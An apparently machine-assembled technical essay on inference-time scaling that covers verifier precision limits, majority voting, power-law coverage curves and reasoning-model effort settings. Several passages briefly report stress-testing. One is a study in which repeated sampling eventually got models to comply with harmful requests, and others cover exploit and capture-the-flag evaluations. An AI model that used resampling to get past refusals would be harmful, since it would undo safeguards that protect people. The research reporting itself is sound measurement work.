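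Dorner and colleagues tested the theory by having Qwen3 and Llama models answer questions and score the answers. They collected 1,000 answers to each of a few questions, and the accuracies predicted from the ROC curve closely matched the measured ones. On one school mathematics question, different verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to three attempts and then diverged. Across all of GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters were equally good at low budgets but differed at higher ones. Accuracy was higher with rejection sampling than with best-of-N at small budgets on both GSM8K and MATH500, but this advantage disappeared as the budget grew. These budgets count attempts rather than tokens, so they don't account for differences in answer length.

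The best threshold also depends on the budget. Iyengar studied a language model that scored software fixes written by an AI agent. When the agent made only one attempt, submitting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's method for choosing thresholds used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

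### Unit tests that miss bugs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made the precision ceiling a prominent topic with *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, a study of short programming tasks. Each task has unit tests that run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one. The researchers used the original tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and much larger sets of tests for the same tasks as the truth. They collected at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

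One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted every number to a whole number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Drawing more samples and checking them against those tests would not expose the bug.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For some models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single, unchecked program from GPT-4o. These models cannot catch up with GPT-4o by trying again, even with an unlimited budget. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. They were common on HumanEval, where the tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of 150 tasks.

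Iyengar measures a different quantity from Stroebl and colleagues, so his result only seems to be the opposite of theirs. Across 17 models on HumanEval, he reports that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication, but his figure is f, the share of wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many correct programs the model writes. For example, if a weak model with the lower f is right 10% of the time, a strong model with the higher f is right 90% of the time, and every correct program passes, then 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model makes far fewer mistakes, although they are probably closer to being right and so harder to catch.

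For verifiers that give scores, the threshold explains much of the rise in f. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from two Llama models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from the larger Llama more often. When he reset the threshold so that 90% of each Llama's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. Unit tests have no threshold, so this adjustment can't be made for them.

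### When a wrong answer costs something

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if submitting a wrong program does harm but submitting nothing does not. With a benefit of 1 for each correct program and a penalty of 4 for each wrong one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined, and with large enough penalties it was zero.

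For a single problem, every attempt has the same odds and payoffs as the last, so the solver should either keep going or never start. The formula therefore doesn't give a small optimal number of attempts, such as five. In the opening example with p = 0.05, an attempt produces a correct accepted answer 4.5% of the time and a wrong accepted answer 4.75% of the time. A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer is already enough to make submitting nothing the better choice.

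The best number of attempts can be small when some problems are easier than others. Stroebl and colleagues describe the results of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HumanEval using two kinds of task. The model succeeds 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones, so the precision ceiling is 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones.

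With a penalty of 1, the first attempt adds an average net benefit of 0.45 per task. The second adds only 0.02, because the tests have already accepted a program for 90% of the easy tasks and the remaining tasks are mostly hard. The third reduces the net benefit by 0.01, so the best number of attempts is two. Accuracy keeps rising to its ceiling with further attempts, but wrong submissions rise faster.

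The best number of attempts was much higher for some weaker models, including the Code Llama family when the penalty was low, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. The models they tested are now old, and stronger models may run into different gaps in the tests. But the argument assumes only that wrong programs sometimes pass the tests, whichever models write them.

Average accuracy on a benchmark can keep rising slowly long after accuracy on some problems has levelled off, because the check is more reliable on some problems than on others. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but had high false acceptance rates on some. Accuracy levels off early on the problems with weak tests and keeps following coverage on the rest.

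He also tested whether the formula can use a small pilot sample to forecast accuracy at up to 8,192 attempts. With a simulated verifier, a version of the formula that allowed for variation between problems was wrong by 1.9 percentage points on average. A power law fitted to the pilot was wrong by 7.6 points because it kept predicting growth. With the real CodeContests tests, the errors were 2.1 points for the formula and 2.8 for the power law. The power law was better at forecasting the accuracy of the top-scoring answer.

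### Counting votes

A majority vote needs no verifier. The solver writes N answers and submits the most common one. As N grows, the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, so accuracy on a single problem approaches 100% if that answer is correct and 0% if it isn't.

If a question has only two possible answers and a model is right 55% of the time, a majority vote over 11 samples is right 63% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples is right 84% of the time. If the model is right 45% of the time, the same votes are right 37% and 16% of the time. When wrong samples are spread across many different answers, the correct answer can win with a much smaller share. For example, a correct answer that the model gives 27% of the time will win once there are enough samples, as long as no single wrong answer reaches 27%.

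The limit on a benchmark is therefore the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Iyengar reanalysed the Llama model's attempts at mathematics problems from Brown and colleagues. Coverage reached 98%, but the accuracy of the majority vote stayed near 43%. On more than half of the problems, the model could find the correct answer but gave a particular wrong answer at least as often.

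A vote can still beat a verifier when the model is usually right. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) compared the two on questions about videos. When the vote was right more than about 87% of the time, no verifier in the study improved on it, and on one benchmark both verifiers tested did significantly worse. The vote also needs only the answers themselves, whereas a verifier has to process every candidate.

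### Asking more judges

Voting can also combine several verdicts on one answer. As with rechecking steps, this helps less when the judges make the same mistakes, and a majority may then make those mistakes more consistently than a single judge.

Let T be the chance that a panel accepts a correct answer and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Iyengar proves that enlarging the panel lowers the precision ceiling exactly when it increases F by a larger factor than it increases T. This follows from the odds rule, in which only the ratio of T to F matters.

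In his example, 40% of attempts are correct. Every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive and fool a randomly chosen judge 75% of the time, while the rest fool one only 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, which gives a ceiling of 56%. A very large panel accepts all the persuasive wrong answers and none of the others, so the ceiling falls to 50%. If each judge instead had a 60% chance of accepting any given correct answer, a large panel would accept all the correct answers. Replacing a single judge with that panel would then raise the ceiling from 46% to 53%, even though the panel would accept more wrong answers.

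Iyengar then used verdicts from eight language models on answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. He treated each call as drawing a verdict from one of the eight models at random, and compared the verdict from one call with the majority verdict from nine.

| | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct answers | up by 2.6% | up by 7% |
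| Acceptance of wrong answers | up by 5.2% | down by 25% |
| Problems where the ceiling fell | 61% | at most 14% |
| Average ceiling across problems | about 72%, unchanged | from 57% to 64% |
| Change in accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points at 4 attempts, +4.8 at 64 |

The two upper rows give changes relative to the original rates. On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so adding more judges could not help much. The extra calls lowered precision only slightly on most problems. Their main drawback was that the same computation could have been used for more attempts.

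Judges' error rates also vary with a problem's difficulty. Using one average τ and f for every GPQA problem, Iyengar predicted that nine calls at 64 attempts would add 10.0 points, about twice the real gain. His prediction fell to 4.6 points when he used each problem's own rates.

### Why a proof checker has no such ceiling

A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so f is zero. Every accepted answer is then correct, s equals τp, and the formula becomes

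1 − (1 − τp)^N.

This is the coverage formula with p slightly reduced, because the checker may reject some valid proofs, for instance by running out of time. On the problem with p = 0.005, where the imperfect verifier capped accuracy at 8%, a sound checker with τ = 0.9 would allow 36% accuracy after 100 attempts (40,000 tokens at 400 tokens per attempt) and 99% after 1,000 attempts (400,000 tokens). False rejections increase the number of attempts the solver needs but don't limit the accuracy it can eventually reach, unless the checker rejects every valid proof the model can write.

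Lean accepts valid but useless steps, but this does no harm here because a complete valid proof has by definition reached the goal. Selection is also trivial, since any accepted proof will do. Success then depends only on whether the model ever writes a proof, and no budget helps if p is zero.

The guarantee covers only the statement the checker received. If someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different statement. Every attempt at that problem shares the mistake, so more attempts do not correct it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that translating ordinary mathematics into formal language remains a significant obstacle.

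One study examined evaluation without formal proofs, where an evaluator compares only the final answer with an answer key. Human annotators read solutions with correct final answers and looked for logical errors, missing steps, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. They kept finding flawed solutions as the number of attempts grew, and found them more often on harder problems. These flawed solutions affected coverage more than the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer, because a single lucky attempt makes a problem count as covered. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one of the tests in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would reach 63% coverage in 1,000 attempts without solving any of the problems.

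## Why would a benchmark average rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget?

In these models, a log-linear gain over four or five tenfold increases in budget has to come from averaging over problems, because neither systematic search nor independent attempts give a log-linear curve on a single problem. A systematic search makes most of its gains in the last tenfold increase. Independent attempts with a low success rate go from 10% to 90% coverage while their number grows 22-fold, which is only 1.3 tenfold increases. An imperfect check on the answers doesn't straighten the curve either.

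The closest thing to an exception is a single run of a program with a heavy-tailed running time, such as Gomes and colleagues' program for filling in a grid of symbols. The chance that the run has finished can rise slowly over many tenfold increases in the time allowed. But that chance is also an average, taken over the random choices the program makes early in the run.

### Problems of many depths

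Suppose a benchmark has ten problems, one at each depth from 1 to 10, with b options at every step. With a budget of N nodes, a solver that knows the depth and searches systematically can finish a tree of depth about log N / log b, so its accuracy is roughly the share of problems no deeper than that. With b = 3, a tenfold increase in the budget lets the solver search 2.1 levels deeper. Each level holds a tenth of the problems, so accuracy rises by 21 points. With b = 10, the same increase adds one level and 10 points.

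| Token budget | One problem of depth 8, b = 3 | Average over ten depths, b = 3 | Average over ten depths, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 27% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 48% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 69% | 32% |
| 1 million | 100% | 89% | 42% |
| 10 million | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The averages run slightly above the share of finished trees because the solver sometimes finds the goal in a tree it has only partly searched. This smooths the steps between levels. Each line ends when the solver finishes the deepest tree, at 4.4 million tokens with b = 3 and 556 billion with b = 10. Iterative deepening moves both lines slightly to the right.

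The lines are straight because the problems' depths are evenly spread. If most of the problems had depths of 4 to 6, the average would rise steeply around the budgets needed to finish searching those trees and slowly at other budgets.

### Success rates spread over many powers of ten

Independent attempts also produce a straight line. Suppose the single-attempt success rates on a benchmark are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 1 in 100,000, so each tenfold range holds a fifth of the problems. After N attempts, the solver has probably solved the problems with success rates well above 1/N and probably not those with rates well below it. Multiplying N by ten therefore adds another fifth of the problems, which raises the benchmark average by 20 points.

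The average can be worked out almost exactly. As long as N is well below 100,000, coverage is very close to

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / ln(100,000).

The Nth attempt therefore adds about 8.7/N percentage points, and the sum grows like the logarithm of N. Coverage is 9% after one attempt, 25% after 10, 45% after 100, 65% after 1,000, 84% after 10,000 and 98% after 100,000. Each tenfold increase adds close to 20 points, except the first and last, which add less because there are no problems beyond the ends of the range.

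This is the same result as the one for depths. In an unguided search, an attempt succeeds with probability p = b^−d, so each extra level lowers the logarithm of p by the same amount. Evenly spread depths therefore give success rates that are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. Ten levels with b = 3 cover 4.8 tenfold steps, so accuracy again rises by 100/4.8, or 21, points per step. Measured in tokens, the line for independent attempts is a little shallower, since attempts at deeper problems are longer. A systematic search, which keeps track of finished branches, mostly moves the line to the left.

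*DecompRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write modular code, states the argument in a general form. It defines a problem's difficulty as log(1/p), the logarithm of the average number of attempts needed to solve it. The coverage curve shows what share of the problems have at most a given difficulty, and its slope at any budget shows how many problems become solvable around that budget. This assumes that each problem is solved after exactly its average number of attempts. In practice, the curve for a single problem rises over more than a tenfold increase in budget, so the benchmark curve smooths out the distribution of difficulties, and narrow gaps and clusters hardly show.

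This argument doesn't require the solver to search. If a model did ordinary step-by-step calculations that needed 1,000 tokens on about a third of the problems, 10,000 on another third and 100,000 on the rest, its benchmark score would also rise by similar amounts with each tenfold increase in budget. A straight line therefore matches what search predicts for an evenly spread test, but it doesn't establish that the model is searching.

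### How very hard problems produce a power law

The best data on such curves come from repeated sampling. Brown and colleagues measured coverage on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs, programming contests and real software issues. With 10,000 attempts per problem, a very small model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27% to 57% on the competition mathematics. For most models and tasks, coverage after N attempts roughly followed

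exp(−A × N^−α),

where A and α are constants fitted to each curve. The formula fitted less well in some cases, most noticeably on the formal proofs. Once coverage is high, the share of problems still unsolved is about A × N^−α, which is a power law.

A power law seems odd at first because the chance of failing a single problem falls much faster. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, so each extra attempt reduces it by the same fraction. Under a power law, the share of problems left unsolved shrinks by a fixed fraction only each time N is multiplied by a fixed factor.

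Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed the results of seven Pythia models on 128 of the mathematics problems, along with attempts to get newer models to comply with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and each request, yet in nearly every case the average followed a power law. They traced the difference to a small share of problems with extremely low success rates. The failure rate on each of these would eventually fall quickly too, but at any given budget some of them remain unsolved.

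They also proved which distributions of success rates have this effect. For large N, the average follows a power law with exponent α if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like

C × p^(α−1),

and, under mild conditions, only if it does. The reason is simple enough to sketch. After N attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Adding up the density from 0 to 1/N gives a share of (C/α) × N^−α. The exact result is at most 12% smaller when α is between 0 and 1.

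With α = 1, the density near zero is flat. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on a linear scale, the unsolved share is 1/(N + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. A smaller α puts more problems close to zero, so the unsolved share falls more slowly. As α approaches 0, the density approaches C/p, which is an even spread on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line is the limiting case of ever shallower power laws. The line cannot continue forever, because a density of C/p extending all the way to zero would add up to infinitely many problems. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed this case with a minimum success rate above zero and found that the unsolved share falls exponentially beyond a certain budget.

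The measured success rates did have the right kind of tail, and for the Pythia models the exponents computed from the tail closely matched those fitted to the average curves. Some of that match was inevitable, because the success rates on individual problems completely determine the average if attempts are independent. The tail's true shape is harder to establish, since 10,000 attempts can't measure a success rate far below 1 in 10,000, so estimates of the lowest rates depend on the fitted distribution.

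The case where the power law failed is stronger evidence. One model, Llama 3 8B, complied with every harmful request within the attempts allowed, so it had no tail of nearly impossible requests. Its average failure rate fell faster than any power law, as the theory requires. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) states the general result that if the density drops off fast enough near zero, the unsolved share eventually falls below every power law.

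### How long does a shallow power law look straight?

In Brown and colleagues' formula, coverage rises fastest at 37%, at a rate of 85 × α percentage points per tenfold increase in attempts, where α is the exponent. The slope stays within a fifth of that maximum as coverage climbs from 16% to 62%, which takes about 0.59/α tenfold increases in attempts. A smaller exponent therefore gives a longer straight stretch.

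The last column below uses a result from *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). In the power-law stage, halving the share of unsolved problems takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts.

| Exponent α | Steepest slope, in points per tenfold step | Tenfold steps from 16% to 62% | Extra attempts to halve the unsolved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 0.6 | 2 times as many |
| 0.37 (Pythia-12B) | 31 | 1.6 | 6.5 times |
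| 0.28 (Pythia-160M) | 24 | 2.1 | 12 times |
| 0.19 (Pythia-70M) | 16 | 3.0 | 36 times |
| 0.1 | 8 | 5.9 | 1,024 times |

The three Pythia exponents come from Schaeffer and colleagues' fits to the mathematics results. For Pythia-12B, the fitted curve gains 16, 30, 25 and 15 points in the four tenfold steps from 1 to 10,000 attempts. The middle two steps would probably look log-linear if plotted alone, but the curve over all four is clearly S-shaped.

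These exponents don't necessarily describe the extreme tail. The theorem is about large N, when most problems have been solved, but Pythia-70M's fitted curve has reached only 26% after 10,000 attempts, so its exponent mainly reflects how the bulk of the problems are spread. *DecompRL* shows that if the whole formula holds at every budget, difficulty follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the hard side. A smaller α means a wider bell. This distribution therefore differs from the even spread at both ends but looks much the same in the middle.

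### The same average, a very different curve

A benchmark's average success rate is a poor guide to what more attempts will achieve. In an example Iyengar takes from Brown and colleagues' data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on a set of 128 math problems. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts per problem would give 1 − 0.73^10, or 96% coverage. The actual success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

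Bay and Yearick prove that, with two or more attempts, any spread of success rates gives lower coverage than equal rates with the same average. For example, two problems with success rates of 50% and 4% also average 27%. Ten attempts almost certainly solve the first and have a 34% chance of solving the second, so average coverage is 67%. Most of the attempts on the easier problem come after it has already been solved, while ten attempts are often too few for the harder one.

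They also estimated the spread in the same data. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because they share its difficulty, and for this model the correlation is 0.48. That correlation and the average of 27% together determine one member of the beta family, a flexible set of distributions between 0 and 1, with a tail exponent of about 0.29. The table compares this distribution's predictions with the measured coverage.

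| Attempts | All problems equally hard | Beta distribution | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 96% | 59% | 61% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 79% | 83% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 94% | 98% |

A beta distribution, with only two parameters, comes close to the real curve, but it predicts that about seven problems would remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts, and the model left two. This set has fewer almost impossible problems than the distribution's smooth tail would suggest.

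The measured curve isn't log-linear either. It gains 34 points with the first tenfold increase in budget, 22 with the second, and less than 16 over the next two combined. Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts so high in the difficulty range that few problems soon remain unsolved. The Pythia models start near the bottom of that range, so most of the S-shaped curve is still ahead of them.

Researchers now use such distributions to make forecasts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lets the beta distribution vary with a model's size and training data to predict coverage for models nobody has trained. It isn't clear that starting from a distribution gives better forecasts than extending the curve. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that fitting the distribution first cut the relative error in the estimated exponent to about a tenth. But when Iyengar forecast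 coverage from small samples of real attempts, his method, which also starts from a distribution of difficulty, was off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 2.6 for a fitted power law.

### What tilts the line and what moves it sideways

Better guidance should make the line steeper. If a guide lowers the effective branching factor from 3 to 2, a tenfold increase in budget lets the search reach 3.3 more levels instead of 2.1, and the slope on the ten-level benchmark rises from 21 to 33 points per tenfold increase. The improvement compounds with depth, so the deepest problems benefit most.

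An improvement that helps every problem by the same factor shifts the line left without changing its slope. If a solver needs half as many tokens per node, or its success rate doubles on every hard problem, the shift is 0.3 of a tenfold step. Plotting two models on the same test could therefore show which kind of advantage the better one has.

Brown and colleagues made almost this comparison and found that models from the same family traced S-curves with similar slopes but different horizontal positions. Each model therefore had to multiply its attempts by about the same factor to raise coverage from one given level to another. Under the search model, this suggests that larger models in a family were better by a similar factor on easy and hard problems, rather than mainly better at each step.

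The fitted exponents suggest that the curves are only approximately sideways shifts of one another, since exact shifts would have the same α. Pythia-160M reaches 37% coverage at about 840 attempts and Pythia-12B at about 46, while the steepest slope rises from 24 to 31 points. Most of the difference is therefore a shift, but the larger model's curve is also somewhat steeper. Pythia-70M, with an exponent of 0.19, fits the pattern of equal slopes least well.

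The slope depends just as much on the test. With b = 3, the solver that gains 21 points per tenfold budget on a benchmark with ten levels would gain 42 on one with five levels and 10 on one with twenty, with the same search ability. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds the same dependence in a simplified, exactly solvable model of learning. Once training has made the model's systematic error negligible, the final slope depends only on the tail of very hard cases. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, similarly gives each benchmark its own slope, because scores rise more slowly with a model's capability when a test has a wider spread of difficulty.

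So if a model's score rises 15 points with each tenfold increase in budget on one test and 30 points on another, that doesn't show that the model searches more efficiently on the second. Comparing the slopes requires knowing how problem difficulty is distributed in each test.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimated the spread of difficulty in 25 popular benchmarks from the success rates of many models. On its scale, each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by the same factor. For hard problems, an even spread on this scale is therefore nearly the same as an even spread of log p, the condition for a straight line. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were far from even. To make them even, their problems would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full range. A test with its problems spread evenly over only the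 middle 60% of the range would need an average move of a tenth.

Even spreads of difficulty may still be common enough to make straight lines familiar. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern. Both are conjectures. If the second is right, published curves are straighter than typical ones.

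Some benchmarks also have wide gaps in difficulty between problems. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on difficulties inside such a gap, its score may not change at all, however often one repeats the test. Likewise, as the token budget grows, the curve can stay flat until the budget is large enough to solve the next group of problems, as in the earlier two-problem benchmark. If the measurements stop in the gap, accuracy seems to have plateaued, although the model may still be getting better at problems the test doesn't contain.

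The line also has to flatten at the top, because the solver eventually runs out of problems it can solve on a finite test. Bay and Yearick show that coverage levels off at 100% minus the share of problems with a success rate of zero. No finite number of failures can establish that a rate is exactly zero, however. All the Pythia models scored 0% on the programming contests after 10,000 attempts per problem, which could mean that they had no chance of solving any or that they needed many more attempts.

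Sometimes a problem goes unsolved because its answer key is wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every school mathematics problem in Brown and colleagues' sample except one with an incorrect answer key, on which it was marked wrong 10,000 times.

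## Do reasoning models show the predicted gains and plateaus?

OpenAI made accuracy curves for reasoning models famous when it introduced o1 in September 2024. One plot showed o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rising almost linearly with the logarithm of the computation it used to answer. The computation axis had no numbers, so nobody outside the company could work out how many percentage points a tenfold increase in computation added.

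In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues published a curve of accuracy against reasoning length that others could reproduce. Their model, s1, was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 1,000 worked solutions. They controlled the length of its reasoning with a method they called budget forcing, which cut the reasoning off to shorten it and added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop to lengthen it. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on the 30-problem 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems, and then accuracy levelled off.

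### Effort settings on recent models

Developers now sell reasoning models with effort settings, such as low, medium and high, that change how long the model reasons. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at five settings on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. The model used 13.1 million output tokens for the whole index at the lowest setting and 143.7 million at the highest, an 11-fold increase. Its score rose from 58 to 66, or about 7.7 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

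The second-highest setting, xhigh, scored 65, and the highest, max, scored only one point more for 38% more money. On newer versions of the index, the order of the two settings varies. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* puts max first, with a score of 53, while another Artificial Analysis page lists xhigh as the top setting, with 50. The curve is probably close to flat at the highest settings.

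OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher at each more expensive effort setting. We can infer this because Artificial Analysis (2026) found that all the model's settings lie on the frontier of score against cost, meaning that no cheaper option scores as high.

For the newest models, developers mostly publish one score per test instead of a curve across effort levels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores at the highest available effort, with a few exceptions. One is the model's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of software changes, which was measured at xhigh effort. Anthropic doesn't say whether the model scored lower at max. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the highest score achieved at any effort level. Choosing the best setting after seeing the scores hides any decline at higher effort and favours settings that scored well by chance.

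Effort curves also have a different horizontal axis from the search model's curves. The search model's curves plot accuracy against a cap on tokens, while effort curves plot it against the tokens actually used, which can be far below the cap when a problem is easy. In the earlier benchmark, with one problem at each depth from 1 to 10 and three options per step, raising the cap from 1 million to 4.4 million tokens lifts a systematic search from 89% to 100%. Its average use rises only from about 190,000 to 330,000 tokens, because most of its searches had already finished under the lower cap. The same 11-point gain requires a 4.4-fold increase in the cap but only a 1.7-fold increase in average use, so an effort curve can look much steeper than a curve plotted against the cap.

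Some tests can show almost no curve because scores are already near 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, it solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 55.9% to 68.7%. The two models gained about the same, 11 and 13 points, but Astra had only 12 points left to gain, while Sol had 44. If all tasks had been equally hard for Sol, four independent attempts would have brought it to 96%, so it evidently failed many of the same tasks every time.

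### Seven tests with up to 100 million tokens

The AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues covers the widest range of token budgets. The researchers ran six models, three from the Claude Opus line and three from the GPT-5 line, on five tests: 86 command-line tasks from TerminalBench, 100 software issues from SWE-Bench Pro, 12 problems from FrontierMath, 100 hard medical conversations from HealthBench, and 100 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, excluding multiple-choice questions. Token caps ranged from 5 million to 30 million per run.

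The study also reused results from two cybersecurity tests with higher token caps. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string, with 50 million tokens each. Five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens. In all, the study covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

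A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. After each one, the model was prompted to refine the answer or try something substantially different. When the text grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. This let runs continue far beyond the context window, but the model could no longer see all its failed branches. Every model ran each task five times with feedback on whether its answer was correct and five times without, when it learned only that the answer had been saved. The exception was the cybersecurity tasks, where all runs had feedback.

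The researchers measured how much accuracy rose between the largest token budget that evaluators typically use and the study's own cap. Those ranges vary enormously, so the last column of the table divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget within its range.

| Test | Budget range | Average gain, in points | Points per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
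| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software tests as having little room to improve beyond typical budgets. But TerminalBench scores were rising nearly as fast as FrontierMath scores for each tenfold increase in tokens. TerminalBench's gain looks small because its typical budget was already 73% of the cap. The starting points for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are rough because the published limits counted only output tokens, while the study also counts input tokens.

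Gains varied widely across models on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, with a spread almost as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath results cover only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about 1.4 more problems solved per model.

These slopes are lower than the 21 points per tenfold increase that the search model predicts when problems are spread evenly across ten depths, with three options at each step. An even spread could produce 6.3 points only if difficulty covered 16 tenfold increases, from problems that take one attempt to problems that take 10^16. More likely, many questions on Humanity's Last Exam were either already solved at 64,000 tokens or still out of reach at 5 million, and the extra tokens helped with those in between.

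### Which curves were still rising?

A curve counted as levelling off if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase.

By that rule, the curves for TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag exercises were still rising at the cap for every model. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving. The other two were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stalled early in the attack, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed most of it. FrontierMath curves flattened sooner for the two oldest models than for most of the newer ones. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of six models levelled off before the cap, but none did so before 64,000 tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, all six models had flattened by 16,000 tokens.

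The rule is very sensitive on small tests. FrontierMath has 60 runs per model in each feedback condition, so a single run that succeeds during the last doubling gives a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold step. Even with both conditions pooled, one such success in 120 runs gives 2.8 points. A FrontierMath plateau therefore means no run succeeded between 5 million and 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, two such successes in 500 runs are enough to count as growth.

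### How the runs ended

Most runs stopped before reaching the cap because a second model compared the submissions and ended a run when at least three in a row were equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended between 92% and 100% of runs on every test except TerminalBench, where it ended 66%. The flat right-hand part of many curves therefore covers runs that had already stopped. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench, where a third of the runs without feedback used the whole budget.

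Models often repeated answers even after being told they were wrong. With this feedback, 46% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and about 30% on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro ended in repetition. A systematic search would never return to an answer it had ruled out. Some of these models may have stopped searching and repeated an answer because the software kept prompting them to submit again.

Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where submissions after the first raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. The other three tests showed no statistically significant effect. Feedback mostly helped by keeping the model trying after a wrong answer it might otherwise have settled on. It didn't help by identifying which submission was correct, because the evaluator credited any correct submission in both conditions.

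The number of submissions needed to reach 90% of the gain also differed by benchmark. FrontierMath and HealthBench needed only 3, while Humanity's Last Exam needed 12 or 13. TerminalBench needed 5 with feedback and 14 without.

A run keeps its credit after one correct submission, so its curve can never fall. The curves measure coverage within a run, which counts a right answer even if the model later abandons it. In a secondary analysis of the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or only the last submission. Success rates fell on most tests, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, success rates did not change, because models that found a correct fix kept it. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some tests.

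### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that could use the whole budget with ten runs that each got a tenth of it. A task counted as solved if any run solved it.

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
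| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |

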